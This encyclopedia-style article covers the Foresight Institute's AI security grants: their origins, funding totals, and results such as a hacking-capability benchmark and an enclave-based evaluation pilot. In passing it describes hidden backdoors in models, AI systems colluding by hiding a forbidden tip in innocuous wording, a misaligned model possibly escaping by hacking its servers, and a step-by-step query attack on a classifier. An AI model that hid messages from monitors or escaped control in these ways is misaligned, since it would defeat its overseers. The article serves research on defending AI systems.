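# Foresight Institute's grants for security technologies protecting AI systems

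## How the grant area began, up to August 2023

The Foresight Institute is a small non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area that gives grants and prizes and runs fellowships and workshops in fields it thinks larger funders neglect. According to its own history, Christine Peterson and Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology, founded it in 1986. In August 2023 it opened its first grant programme, on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. One of the programme's three areas (the security area) paid for computer security, cryptography and related work to protect AI systems. The other two covered brain technology and the behaviour of many AI systems together.

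### What there is to secure

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Producing the weights takes a great deal of money and computing power, but anyone with access to the file can copy them, and whoever has a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The model runs on a stack of hardware and software, including chips, operating systems and the code that records what the model does. An intruder who controls these can alter the model or hide its activity from the people monitoring it. The model also interacts with people and other systems, such as users who give it instructions, services it logs in to and other AI systems. An attacker can get in through any of them, and a model with harmful aims could escape the same way.

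Formal verification, one of five tools that recur in Foresight's plans for this work, means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated specification. A tester might run a sorting routine on a thousand lists of numbers and look for mistakes, while a verifier proves that for every possible list, the output contains the same numbers in rising order. The favourite example in Foresight's circle is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can touch) whose developers proved its security properties. Such a proof is only as good as its specification, and it depends on the chip behaving as modelled.

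Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Suppose three colleagues want to know their average salary. One earns 50 thousand and splits the 50 into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, say 12, 71 and −33. This colleague keeps one number and gives one to each of the others, who do the same with their own salaries. Each person then adds up the three numbers they hold and announces the total. The three totals add up to the combined salaries, and dividing by three gives the average without anyone disclosing their salary. Training a model on hospital records this way has the same aim but takes far more arithmetic.

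A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the classroom example, someone has a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and the owner says whether they were swapped. A bluffer would guess right half the time, so the chance of bluffing through twenty rounds is about one in a million. The friend still doesn't learn which ball is red. An AI developer could use such a proof to show that a particular model earned a particular test score without sharing the model's weights.

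Secure enclaves use hardware for a similar purpose. An enclave is an isolated part of a computer that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. A hospital could rent a server, check the chip's signed statement that it has loaded only the agreed program, and then send its patient records encrypted so that the server's owner can't read them. The hospital still has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

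The last of the five, the principle of least authority (or least privilege), is a design rule that gives every user or program only the access its legitimate purpose requires. Allison Duettmann, Foresight's chief executive, explains it in *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* (2023). A photo editor, for example, should be able to open the photo its user picked, but not the whole disk. The computer scientist Norm Hardy described what can happen without this rule in a case known as the confused deputy. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory that held both its statistics and the billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing records told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote them. An AI assistant that reads its owner's email and obeys an instruction hidden in a message is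 in much the same position.

### From strategy workshops to a grant programme

Duettmann began hosting yearly AI strategy workshops at Foresight in 2017. They covered how researchers, policymakers and companies might coordinate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. From 2020 the workshops focused more on security and cryptography, where Foresight already had a strong community, according to its later appeal for donations.

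That community overlapped with the blockchain industry. Mark S. Miller, a Foresight senior fellow, designed programming languages that enforce least authority inside a program, and is chief scientist of Agoric, which works on smart contracts (agreements that software carries out automatically). Dean Tribble, also of Agoric, sits on Foresight's board. Foresight held its first workshop under the joint heading of cryptography, AI and security in San Francisco in October 2022. Many participants came from blockchain companies such as Protocol Labs and Worldcoin, and a handful came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

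Duettmann and King (2022) wrote in *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop* that the workshop was held because work where these fields meet was underfunded and overlooked by specialists in each field. In a talk there, Miller argued that people cooperate over computer infrastructure with extremely bad security, and that the limits of human effort had so far kept attackers from exploiting most of it, but that AI was already changing this.

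One working group at the 2022 meeting wanted to let strangers train a shared model without exposing their data. It aimed to reach its halfway mark, zero-knowledge proofs of a model's performance, in six to twelve months, and fully decentralised training some years later. Another group, which included Miller, Tribble and Duettmann, proposed a Norm Hardy Prize for usable security, meaning software in which the easy way to do something is also the secure way. They argued that consent means little when a user clicks through a warning without understanding it. They asked for $10,000 a year over five years, plus $5,000 for running costs. Foresight launched the prize at the same event as the AI safety grants, with Agoric and Protocol Labs as sponsors, as the recording *Foresight AI Safety Grant & Computer Security Prize Launch* shows.

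The second workshop took place at the Internet Archive in San Francisco on 10 and 11 July 2023. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller (2023) write of sixty invited researchers, engineers and funders in *2023 Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, while Foresight Institute (2023) reports in its overview of the year that fifty gathered. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's effort to align superintelligent AI, spoke about that project. Matjaz Leonardis of Oxford spoke about backdoors in machine-learning models. Someone who controls a model's training can make a secret change to an input produce whatever output they want, and can hide the backdoor in choices that look random.

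Attendees then split into groups and voted on the results. One group worked on collusion, in which AI systems work together against human interests. It planned to catalogue ways AIs might collude and to run simulations showing which conditions, such as private channels or lasting identities, encourage it. Its members recognized that tools for detecting collusion could also be used for surveillance or to stop cooperation that people want. A group on digital identity suggested checking whether a message comes from someone authorized to send it, instead of trying to tell humans from AIs. A third group designed a personal AI assistant that would keep its user's data private.

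The collusion project and the assistant won the vote along with a third project, a tool for mapping arguments automatically, which had little to do with security. Foresight's overview also lists backdoors and hardware security among the project ideas, but neither is the main subject of any of the seven proposals that Duettmann and colleagues wrote up. Foresight showed the attendees its new grant before the official launch and encouraged them to apply, optionally with the projects they had just sketched.

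### The argument for security, and the objection to it

The reasoning behind the security area predates the grants. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that even if the first AGI stays locked in an impenetrable box, knowledge of how to build one will spread, and others will build and release their own. They expect the released AGIs to be good at finding weaknesses in software and inventing attacks on them. The rules that other systems enforce would then be what limits these AGIs, and that enforcement is no stronger than the computers it runs on. They therefore treat trustworthy computer security as a precondition for handling AGI, not as a separate risk.

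They also explain what they think that security is for. In their view, civilisation is already a superintelligence made up of people, institutions and machines. It solves problems that no member could solve alone, and it serves human interests tolerably well to the extent that its members deal with one another voluntarily. They would rather bring AIs into that arrangement than build a single all-powerful AI and hope it has the right values.

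*Gaming the Future*, a book by the same three authors, develops this idea at length. Duettmann (2024), in an updated version of *Gaming the Future*, says the book gives context for Foresight's AI grants. Its ninth chapter, *Welcome New Players* (Foresight Institute), uses the US Constitution as a model. The Constitution's drafters did not expect rulers to have perfect motives, so they gave each official only the power the job needed and had institutions check one another. A world of many specialised AIs, each small compared with the rest combined, could work the same way, provided none can break through the boundaries between them.

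Cryptography would let participants cooperate without revealing private information. In an example from Andrew Trask, Alice encrypts her neural network with a method that allows computation on encrypted data, and sends it to Bob, who trains it on his own records. She decrypts the result, encrypts it again under a different key and sends it to Carol. Alice's model stays private, as do Bob's and Carol's data. Outside evaluators could similarly check a model against an agreed standard without seeing how it works. Doing any of this on a large scale was still prohibitively expensive.

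Duettmann also notes from the earlier paper that a formally secure system's security does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is, which sets security apart from most other approaches to AI safety. Even a highly intelligent attacker can't break a valid proof, but it can look for something that the proof left out.

According to Peterson and colleagues, researchers have known most of the techniques needed for secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s, but adoption is difficult because a multi-trillion-dollar industry is already built on insecure foundations and nobody will rebuild it from scratch. Peterson and colleagues proposed a "genetic takeover", a term borrowed from biology, in which secure systems grow inside the existing ones and gradually displace them, as personal computers displaced mainframes. They listed several such efforts, including seL4, and judged all of them short of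 money. They did not expect a major breach to help, predicting that governments and companies would respond by putting more effort into familiar methods that don't work.

The main objection dates from 2012, when Wei Dai, who wrote a widely used cryptography library, explained in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* why he no longer thought security was the best route to safe AI. He was answering Nick Szabo, who held that computer security questions were the only useful ones to ask about advanced AI and that talk of an AI's goals was hopelessly vague. Dai disagreed for two reasons. First, outside cryptography, attackers keep winning, and even dedicated security software has had holes. Second, a sufficiently general definition of security has to refer to goals. If a hostile AI used a persuasive but wrong argument to get someone in an impregnable fortress to serve its ends, it would be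 odd to call that person secure. Judging whether a person or a machine has been subverted requires specifying what their goals were, and Dai concluded that solving security fully was close to solving the problem of giving AI good aims.

Szabo retreated a little in a short reply. He now called security one of the two most important things to study, along with law, and said the nearest useful equivalent of a goal was a postcondition, a checkable statement of what must be true once a program has finished. A commenter objected that it is easier to restrain the weak than the strong, which is a serious problem for any plan to govern superhuman AI by law.

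Foresight's people have conceded much of Dai's point. *Welcome New Players* opens by arguing that even solving computer security would not be enough, because an AI can stay within its permissions and still profit from misbehaving. Its principal also has to look at incentives, inspect the AI's workings and monitor the effects of its actions. The chapter argues that the aims of any one AI matter less when many others with different aims hold it in check. That works only if the AIs don't collude, and the chapter cites a study by de Witt and colleagues in which an AI hid forbidden inside information about Microsoft in a remark about clouds on the horizon, and a second AI decoded the warning. Duettmann has passed on Drexler's suggestion that collusion becomes less likely as the number and variety of AIs grow, but that is a conjecture. In April 2023 she cited Dai's scepticism as a matter for further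 research and did not try to rebut it.

Dai's objection does not undermine the narrower case for security. A developer gains little from giving a model excellent aims if a thief then copies and retrains the weights, and monitoring a model with bad aims is of little use on a machine the model can break into. The broader hope that secure infrastructure and mutual checks could solve much of the alignment problem is harder to defend.

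### The launch

In August 2023 Duettmann published *Announcing Foresight Institute's AI Safety Grants Program*, which named three areas that Foresight thought potentially under-explored. The first was neurotechnology, including whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain as software) and cheaper approximations of it, as a route to software intelligence with human values. The second was security, described as "Computer security, cryptography, and related techniques to help secure AI systems". The third was simulation and game theory for "multipolar" futures, in which many AIs coexist and none dominates.

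The report on the July workshop, published in December 2023, after the launch, described what that could include. Foresight wanted computer security for AI developers and ways to scale security techniques to more advanced systems. It also wanted cryptographic methods that organisations building AI could use to coordinate and govern themselves, and techniques for verifying or evaluating a model while preserving privacy. It invited work that mapped the area, including work on why it might be a poor area to focus on.

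Foresight expected to give out $1 million to $1.2 million a year across all three areas, and announced no separate sum for security. It accepted applications on a rolling basis and had received more than fifty when it published its *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023) that autumn. The announcement did not name the donor. Foresight's later appeal mentions a recurring donation of about $1 million a year dedicated to the programme.

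Foresight's stated reason for starting then was that AGI might be fewer years away than people had assumed, and in August it asked for projects that could make a difference soon enough. Duettmann and colleagues wrote that Foresight had chosen the areas in light of "the potential for shorter AGI timelines". They explained the connection for brain emulation, where faster progress might bring human-like software intelligence into the world before unaligned AGI, but not for security, where the fit is less obvious. A genetic takeover is slow by design, and Peterson and colleagues had compared it to building codes that make a city safe from earthquakes one renovation at a time. Protecting a developer's weights or finding a private way to test a model suits a short deadline much better than replacing the world's operating systems, but Foresight's call was open to both kinds of project.

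## Who was funded and how much, 2023 to 2024

Three months after the launch, the Foresight Institute had received more than eighty applications and made three grants. It thought fifteen applicants deserved funding, more than its $1 million budget could cover. It later appealed for donations on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects directly. In a report there on its first round, it said it had funded ten projects for $440,000 across all three areas, an average of $44,000 each.

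In that appeal the Foresight Institute wrote that it had often given successful applicants only the lower end of what they asked for, and that the funded projects could have made good use of $2.4 million. By that estimate, they received about 18% of that amount. Another twelve applications, which Foresight thought worth supporting but couldn't afford, had asked for between $890,000 and $3.1 million in total. Adding the $1.96 million that the funded projects lacked gives a shortfall of roughly $2.9 million to $5.1 million, or about three to five times the yearly budget. Foresight made these estimates while asking for money, which gave it a reason to make them high. It gave no breakdown by area, so there is no way to tell how many of the twenty-two applications concerned security.

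Foresight asked Manifund's donors for at least $5,000 and ideally $1 million. It planned to spend 80% of the money on grants, including larger ones for some projects it had already funded, and 20% on administration, such as vetting applicants and evaluating results. Donors could restrict a gift to one area, such as security. It is unclear whether the appeal raised anything.

Foresight also named two ways the programme might fail. The projects might go worse than expected and miss their milestones, or the three areas might matter so little to AI safety that even successful projects would achieve little. Wei Dai had raised a possibility similar to the second, about security, in 2012.

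### The security grantees

Foresight has published the names of many grantees, but there appears to be no public list of what each received. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, the programme's web page as it stood in late 2025, lists seventeen people and organisations without amounts, dates or areas. The names seem to run in the same order as the programme's areas, with security first. Four near the top fit that area:

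- Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, who studies attacks on machine-learning models
- Harriet Farlow of Mileva Security Labs, who set out to estimate how likely attacks on AI systems are
- Apart Research, which organises short research competitions on AI safety
- OpenMined, which builds software for analysing data that the analyst can't see

Uwe Kortshagen of the University of Minnesota comes just before them, but it isn't clear what his grant was for.

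Only some of these grants have a date. Tramèr lists his under 2024 in his CV, along with five other grants, so Foresight was one of several funders of his work. Farlow's dates from July 2024 or earlier, because Foresight had described her project on social media by then. In posts from that period, Foresight also named as grantees Keenan Pepper, Jamie Joyce and Abhinav Singh, whose SecureOps project trains companies to use language models securely. The later list omits all three, so it is incomplete. The grants to Apart and OpenMined could date from any year up to 2025.

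Foresight Institute's call for proposals, *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025), gives the only published guide to the size of individual grants, a range of $10,000 to over $300,000 for earlier grants. The upper figure is about seven times the average grant in the first round.

### The 2024 tax return

Foresight paid out $1,468,345 in grants in 2024, according to Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, which reproduces much of Foresight's Form 990 for that year. US organisations received $778,845, foreign recipients $596,000 and individuals in the US $93,500. Form 990 is the public tax return that US non-profits file each year, and it names many of the organisations they pay. Foresight publishes its 2024 return and an independent audit on its website, according to Foresight Institute's *About*.

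Foresight paid $856,909 in grants in 2023, up from $109,058 in 2022, the last full year before the AI safety programme, according to Siviq's data from the earlier return. The programme probably explains most of the increase, but these totals cover all of Foresight's grants. Even if Foresight paid the first round's $440,000 entirely in 2023, about $417,000 more went to later AI safety awards or other programmes that year.

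Foresight named eleven US organisations in its 2024 return, and its payments to them add up to the $778,845. Five of them may match grantees listed on Foresight's web page.

| US recipient, 2024 | Amount | Stated purpose | Possible match among listed grantees |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Empiriqal | $145,419 | Research grant | None |
| FAR AI | $107,110 | Research grant | None |
| University of Pennsylvania | $100,000 | Research grant | None |
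| Midfield Security | $90,000 | Research grant | None |
| Convergence Analysis | $77,116 | Research grant | Jonas Emanuel Müller |
| MATS Research | $70,000 | Research grant | MATS Research; Kola Ayonrinde |
| Ashgro | $59,200 | Research grant | Perhaps Apart Research |
| Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies | $50,000 | Research grant | Leonardo Christov-Moore |
| Neurotrust | $50,000 | Research grant | PK Douglas |
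| Open Collective Foundation | $20,000 | General purpose | None |
| Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints | $10,000 | General purpose | None |
| **Total** | **$778,845** | | |

The four largest payments, which make up 57% of the US total, went to organisations that aren't on Foresight's list. These payments may still have been for AI safety, because a university or sponsoring charity often receives a grant on behalf of the person who won it, and the list leaves some people out. But the organisations' names and the words "research grant" aren't enough to sort the payments by area.

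Midfield Security, the only recipient with "security" in its name, received $90,000, about 6% of all the grants Foresight paid that year. It is unknown what Midfield did with the money, or whether the work involved protecting AI systems. Foresight described the payment only as a "research grant" and did not include Midfield in its list of grantees or mention it in its social media posts from the first half of 2024.

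Ashgro is a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and manages money for projects without their own charitable status. The $59,200 could plausibly have gone to Apart Research, one of the projects Ashgro has received donations for. But Ashgro has also received money for other projects, including the AI safety group Timaeus, and Foresight didn't name the project in its tax return, so the payment isn't evidence of how much Apart received.

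The money that went abroad, 41% of the year's grants, is even harder to trace because Siviq does not list any of the recipients' names. Tramèr's grant would be in this group if Foresight paid ETH Zurich directly in 2024. The grant of over $300,000 might be too, since the largest payment to a named US organisation was less than half that, but Foresight could also have made it in another year or paid it in instalments.

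OpenMined isn't among the named US recipients either. Foresight may have paid it in a different year or through another organisation.

The security area's share of the 2024 grants therefore can't be calculated. A few payments were clearly for other areas. Müller's project, for example, was a web application for a role-playing game about the future of AI, and the $77,116 to Convergence Analysis was probably for that project. But the unidentified payments are so large that security could have received anywhere from a small part of the total to more than half of it.

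### How the totals fit together

The Foresight Institute reported in its audited accounts for 2024 that its AI safety programme as a whole cost $1,521,588, made up of $1,482,306 in programme spending and $39,282 in management. The total is $53,243 more than all the grants on the tax return.

The tax return figure covers grants from every Foresight programme, while the figure in the accounts covers all costs that Foresight assigned to AI safety, including costs that weren't grants. The accounts also list $32,520 in awards on a separate line, and Foresight may have included those among the grants on its return.

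If all the "research grants" and all the foreign grants were for AI safety, AI safety grants totalled roughly $1.34 million to $1.47 million. The lower figure excludes "general purpose" payments and all payments to individuals, which may have come from other programmes, and the higher figure includes them.

In a newsletter to donors, the Foresight Institute wrote that it had distributed "~$1.5M in AI Safety grant funding" in 2024. This was an estimate, since the institute sent the newsletter before an event on 6 December, long before the year's audit. The figure fits the upper end of the range well but the lower end only loosely.

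The management charge is 2.6% of the programme's cost, compared with the 20% for administration that Foresight had proposed on Manifund. But the accounts record staff pay separately, so running the programme probably cost more than the management charge.

In November 2024 the Foresight Institute announced a budget of $1.5 million to $2 million a year for future grants. It had already spent about $1.5 million in 2024, more than it had originally expected to give each year.

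The larger budget covered four areas, because Foresight had added one for using AI to automate research and forecasting. An even split would have given security $375,000 to $500,000 a year, but Foresight again set no money aside for it. Applications were now due quarterly, and decisions were due within eight weeks of each deadline.

Foresight also described the security area more specifically, asking for working implementations of least authority, seL4-inspired systems and hardened hardware. It added automated red-teaming, in which software looks for weaknesses in an AI system by attacking it with its owner's permission. It still listed cryptography for coordination between organisations, but no longer listed private methods of evaluating a model, which had their own entry in 2023.

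### Where the money came from

Foresight's income grew much faster than its grants. Contributions rose from $2.9 million in 2023 to $8.0 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, which draws on the same tax filings. More than half of the 2024 contributions were in cryptocurrency.

Foresight received $4,508,540 in cryptocurrency that year, and donors restricted all but $17,183 of it to "AI Safety & Endowment". Its tax return lists $4,486,088 as a single contribution, so one donor probably supplied nearly all of it. The public version of the return withholds donors' names, as is normal for a charity of this kind, and the accounts do not show whether this was the programme's recurring donor.

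At least one of Foresight Institute's known funders was paying for work other than security for AI systems. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023) records a $290,000 grant for Existential Hope, which promotes positive visions of the future, and for "tech trees", which map a field's main organisations and obstacles.

Not all of the donated cryptocurrency was for AI safety grants, and even less was for security. Foresight ended 2024 with $2,027,648 in an endowment for whole brain emulation, the only endowment among its restricted funds, so a large part of the gift probably went there.

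Foresight's general rule is to convert most donated cryptocurrency to dollars as soon as it reasonably can, and its board must approve holding it longer. At the end of the year it still held coins that had cost $3,035,112, about four-fifths of that in Bitcoin.

Foresight also had $1,424,369 left that donors had restricted to AI safety. That was nearly as much as the whole programme cost in 2024 and more than three times the total given to the first ten projects.

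## What the funded projects produced

On its page for the security area, the Foresight Institute describes its funded projects as plans, in the grantees' own words. In its later *Request for Proposals*, it reworded four of these descriptions to sound more like results (for example, "Construction of a curated database") but named no findings or publications. The grantees' publications are better evidence, although it isn't always clear which ones Foresight helped fund.

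### Threat models for cryptography in AI

Florian Tramèr's group at ETH Zurich planned to write formal threat models for schemes that use cryptography to protect AI systems. A threat model is a precise statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The group wanted to cover watermarking schemes and defences against adversarial examples. It expected to find new attacks on many existing schemes, and thought people had missed these attacks because they lacked a threat model.

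An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to fool a model. For example, an image classifier might mistake a stop sign with a few altered patches for a speed limit sign, even though a driver could still recognise it. Attackers often use a model's inner workings to calculate which changes will have the most effect, so one possible defence is to use a secret key to hide part of those workings.

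*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), which predates Foresight's grants, proposes a defence of this kind. It assumes that the attacker knows the system's whole design except the key, has the training and test data, and can see the classifier's output for any input.

A simplified example shows why it matters whether an attacker can submit images and read the classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier scrambles every image with a secret key before processing it. An attacker who has the design but not the key can't calculate which pixels to change, but with access to the scores can find useful changes by trial and error. Say the classifier gives a stop sign 62% for "stop" and 38% for "speed limit". The attacker alters a small patch at random, submits the image again, and keeps the change only if the "stop" score falls. If each useful change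 lowers the score by one percentage point, thirteen of them bring it down to 49%, and the classifier labels the sign a speed limit. If one change in twenty is useful, the attack takes about 260 attempts.

The designer could limit how many images each user may submit, but that fails if the attacker can open more accounts. The attacker could also use the training data to build a similar classifier with a different key, find images that fool it and try them on the original. The 2018 defence might withstand both attacks, but the key's secrecy alone doesn't show that it would.

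Watermarks raise the same problem. A watermark in AI-generated text is a hidden pattern, such as a slight preference for certain words, that a detector can recognise. An attacker may want to remove the pattern to pass the text off as human, or forge it to make a person's writing look machine-made. A secret key may prevent forgery but do little to stop someone from removing the pattern by having another model paraphrase the text.

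*SoK: Watermarking for AI-Generated Content* (2024), by Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, including Tramèr, is the paper that best fits the plan. It is an overview of the field that reviews definitions, threat models and ways of evaluating watermarks, so it matches the group's planned work on threat models better than the promised new attacks. It covers only watermarking, and no other paper in Tramèr's CV has a title that clearly fits the half of the plan about adversarial examples and cryptography.

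The paper's subject and date are only weak evidence that it resulted from Foresight's grant. Foresight was one of several funders of Tramèr's work, and he was already attacking schemes of this type before it funded him, as in *NeuraCrypt is not private* (2021). His group also produced prominent work on other subjects during this period, including AgentDojo, a test of attacks on AI agents and defences against them. That work doesn't match the plan, so there is no good reason to attribute it to the grant.

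### Testing AI models' hacking skills

Another grantee planned automated tests of how well language models can hack, using realistic capture-the-flag exercises. The tests would be stateful, meaning that each action changes the target system, as in a real attack. They were meant to help show how much language models could help criminals, and whether a misaligned model might escape human control by hacking the servers it runs on.

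Foresight doesn't name the grantee beside this description, but it was almost certainly Apart Research. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (Anurin, Ng and colleagues, 2024) closely matches the plan. In a post announcing the benchmark, Ng, Anurin and colleagues thank Foresight for supporting the work with its AI safety grant. This is the clearest link between a security grant and a finished result.

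The benchmark has fifteen exercises. Each places a model in an isolated network of simulated computers, where it types commands into a terminal and reads the output. The model succeeds if it finds a hidden piece of text. The network resets after every attempt, so one attempt can't affect the next.

Apart based the exercises on ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. The catalogue lists 637 techniques and sub-techniques under fourteen goals, such as gaining access to a system or stealing data. Many earlier benchmarks reused exercises from hacking competitions, which models might have seen in training, and had no systematic way to show which skills they covered. Apart wrote new exercises, with at least one for each of the fourteen goals, but fifteen exercises can test only about 2% of the catalogue.

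Anurin and colleagues tested fourteen models in eighty configurations, with at least ten attempts at each exercise in each configuration. They counted a model as capable of an exercise if it succeeded even once, because a well-funded attacker could try more often and find better instructions for the model.

That rule makes sense for judging danger, but it makes the result depend on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 26% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and about a 68% chance in 37, which was the average for each pairing of model and exercise. Some pairings had as many as 228 attempts. A model that failed every time might have succeeded with more attempts, so its score is a minimum estimate of its ability.

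Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 75%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o at 73%. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, whose weights anyone can download, scored 69%, so keeping other models' weights private did little to limit access to these skills. The smaller open models failed most exercises.

Apart expected finding a password left in plain sight in a long record of commands to be among the easiest exercises, but the success rate was 3%, and GPT-4o was the only model to manage it. GPT-4o also solved the hardest exercise, but only once in all the trials.

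The format in which models had to write their commands also affected their scores. GPT-4o's success rate was 24.7 percentage points higher with XML than with JSON, so a test using only JSON would have made the model look much less dangerous. The scores for OpenAI's o1 models were probably too low because safety filters blocked many of their attempts. Each pass through the whole benchmark cost about $500, and Ng and colleagues couldn't afford enough runs to get round the filters fully.

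Apart's researchers said they expected their exercises to be "toy tasks" compared with real attacks, and acknowledged leaving out the manipulation of people, which real attackers often rely on. They also said that Inspect, the UK government's testing software, had made their own nearly obsolete. Apart released its software and eleven of the exercises, but held back the four hardest so that attackers couldn't use them to train models. Researchers could also use those four to check whether later models had memorised the public ones.

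The scores are now mainly of historical interest. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete every task in Cybench, another hacking benchmark, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. The UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) found that the model did better than earlier models on capture-the-flag exercises and significantly better on simulated attacks with many steps. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that it had been making its tests steadily harder since 2023 to keep up.

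The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex one in 2026. The model also had the highest success rate for the amount of text processed across various tasks that models had to carry out on their own.

The Forum concluded that the most advanced AI agents can perform complex cybersecurity tasks without human help. The ability that Apart's grant was meant to measure has therefore become a much larger concern. The best models of 2024 already scored about 75% on the test, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

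### Testing a private model with private questions

OpenMined asked Foresight to support its work with the UK's AI Safety Institute. It had signed an agreement with the institute to supply technical infrastructure that would help AI companies, researchers and governments work together on AI safety. OpenMined had first announced a partnership with the institute's predecessor, the UK Frontier AI Taskforce.

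The work deals with a common problem in testing AI. Normally, either the developer has to give an outside evaluator its model's weights, which could leak, or the evaluator has to give the developer its questions. The developer could then train the model to answer them, and the questions themselves may be sensitive.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot with staff from the institute and Anthropic that was designed to avoid this. Each side first makes a mock version of whatever it wants to protect, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher uses the mock versions to write the test, and attaches rules about which data the test may use, when it may run and who may see the results.

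Staff on both sides read the code and approve it. They can also check a signed report from the enclave, the isolated part of a computer where the test will run, to confirm that it has loaded the agreed software. Each side then encrypts its real model or questions and sends them to the enclave. The enclave runs the test, gives the results only to those entitled to them, and shuts down without keeping anything.

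Neither side used real secrets in the pilot. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old and freely available OpenAI model, in place of one of its own. Five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support this kind of protection. Trask and colleagues believed the pilot was the first practical test of the chip's enclave for AI evaluation between two organisations.

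Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. People spent almost all the rest deciding what to allow.

The finding is useful because better hardware wouldn't make the decisions much faster. But it comes from one very small test among cooperative participants, so it provides little evidence of how long approval would take for a valuable model, when lawyers and security teams would also want to be consulted.

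The pilot left several problems unsolved. The researcher could see the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which a company might want to keep secret. A large model would need many chips, and the timing of messages between them could reveal information about the model. The participants had to trust the Microsoft and NVIDIA services that checked the enclave's signed report. They also found the process too technical and wanted something as simple as the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection.

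The pilot is the kind of work OpenMined had asked Foresight to support. But its write-up includes thanks to only four people, from Anthropic and the institute, and doesn't mention a funder. Foresight may have paid for part of the pilot, but there is no direct evidence of this.

OpenMined later acknowledged that the pilot had not reached the main goal, which was for two organisations to protect real secrets from each other. It reached that goal in a later project with Google DeepMind, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Both projects used the PySyft software.

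In the later project, the AI evaluation organisation AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions, and Singapore's AI safety institute then did the same. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or answers. This is much stronger evidence that the method works than the pilot provided, because both sides had confidential material to protect.

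OpenMined thanked many funders for making this possible, but Foresight wasn't among them. It gave most credit to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work formerly called Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *OpenMined software for AI audits* records a $6 million grant from September 2023, which followed support in April 2022. Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, confirms a further $10,943,400 over two years for using PySyft and secure enclaves to evaluate advanced models.

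The two grants total about $16.9 million, around eleven times what Foresight's entire AI safety programme cost in 2024. The first came a month after Foresight opened that programme, so Foresight didn't discover OpenMined or give it its start. A small grant from Foresight could still have helped, particularly with the British work, but it would be wrong to treat the later millions as its result.

OpenMined has gained another government partner. NIST, the US standards agency, plans to use PySyft for AI evaluations that protect both developers' models and other people's data, and to draw on the results for voluntary standards.

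### Incidents, training and boundaries

Harriet Farlow of Mileva Security Labs and her team, including the researcher Tania Sadhani, set out to estimate how often attacks on AI systems happen. Risk assessments usually combine an event's likelihood with the harm it would do, and the team thought researchers had studied the harm from AI attacks much more than their likelihood. Foresight gave the project $50,000, according to *AI Security Likelihood Analysis* by MINT, a research group that advised the team. The team planned to publish an open database of incidents with an analysis of their likelihood, along with articles and talks.

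Estimating the likelihood of an attack from a list of incidents also requires knowing how many systems are in use and how many attacks go unreported. Suppose the database contained twenty attacks in a year on a type of system that 10,000 companies use. That would suggest a yearly risk of 0.2% for each company, if none was attacked twice. But if companies report only one attack in ten, the true figure is 2%.

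The team finished its analysis. In the podcast episode *How Likely Are AI Security Incidents?*, Farlow and Sadhani announced a final report, six months after discussing an interim one, and said it would soon be online. The episode's description gives no figures, and neither the report nor the database is easy to find on the web. Without them, readers cannot judge how the team dealt with missing reports or whether its estimates are useful.

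Foresight Institute's list includes a plan that matches Abhinav Singh's training course for companies. The planned course starts with the basics of language model security and goes on to building AI agents for security work with a company's own data. Participants would practise on a specially built application, through capture-the-flag exercises and simulated attacks. Such a course could make AI systems safer without producing any research, but Foresight describes only its content, and judging its effect would require knowing who took it and what they changed afterwards.

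Foresight also funded a short workshop on "boundaries". In AI safety, a boundary is whatever separates a person, an organisation or another agent from its surroundings, as a membrane separates a cell from its environment. Some researchers hope to define harmful behaviour partly as crossing this boundary without permission. The idea resembles the principle of least authority, which also limits what one party can do to another, but a person's boundary is much harder to define than the set of files a program may open. Participants were to discuss how boundaries relate to safety and plan how to apply the idea. Foresight listed the workshop under security, although the workshop's description doesn't mention computers or cryptography.

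## The 2025 call for proposals and the programme that replaced it

In January 2025 the Foresight Institute raised the annual target for its AI safety grant programme to between $4.5 million and $5.5 million, nearly three times the budget it had announced two months earlier. Foresight again reserved no money for security, but an even split among the four areas would have given security roughly $1.1 million to $1.4 million.

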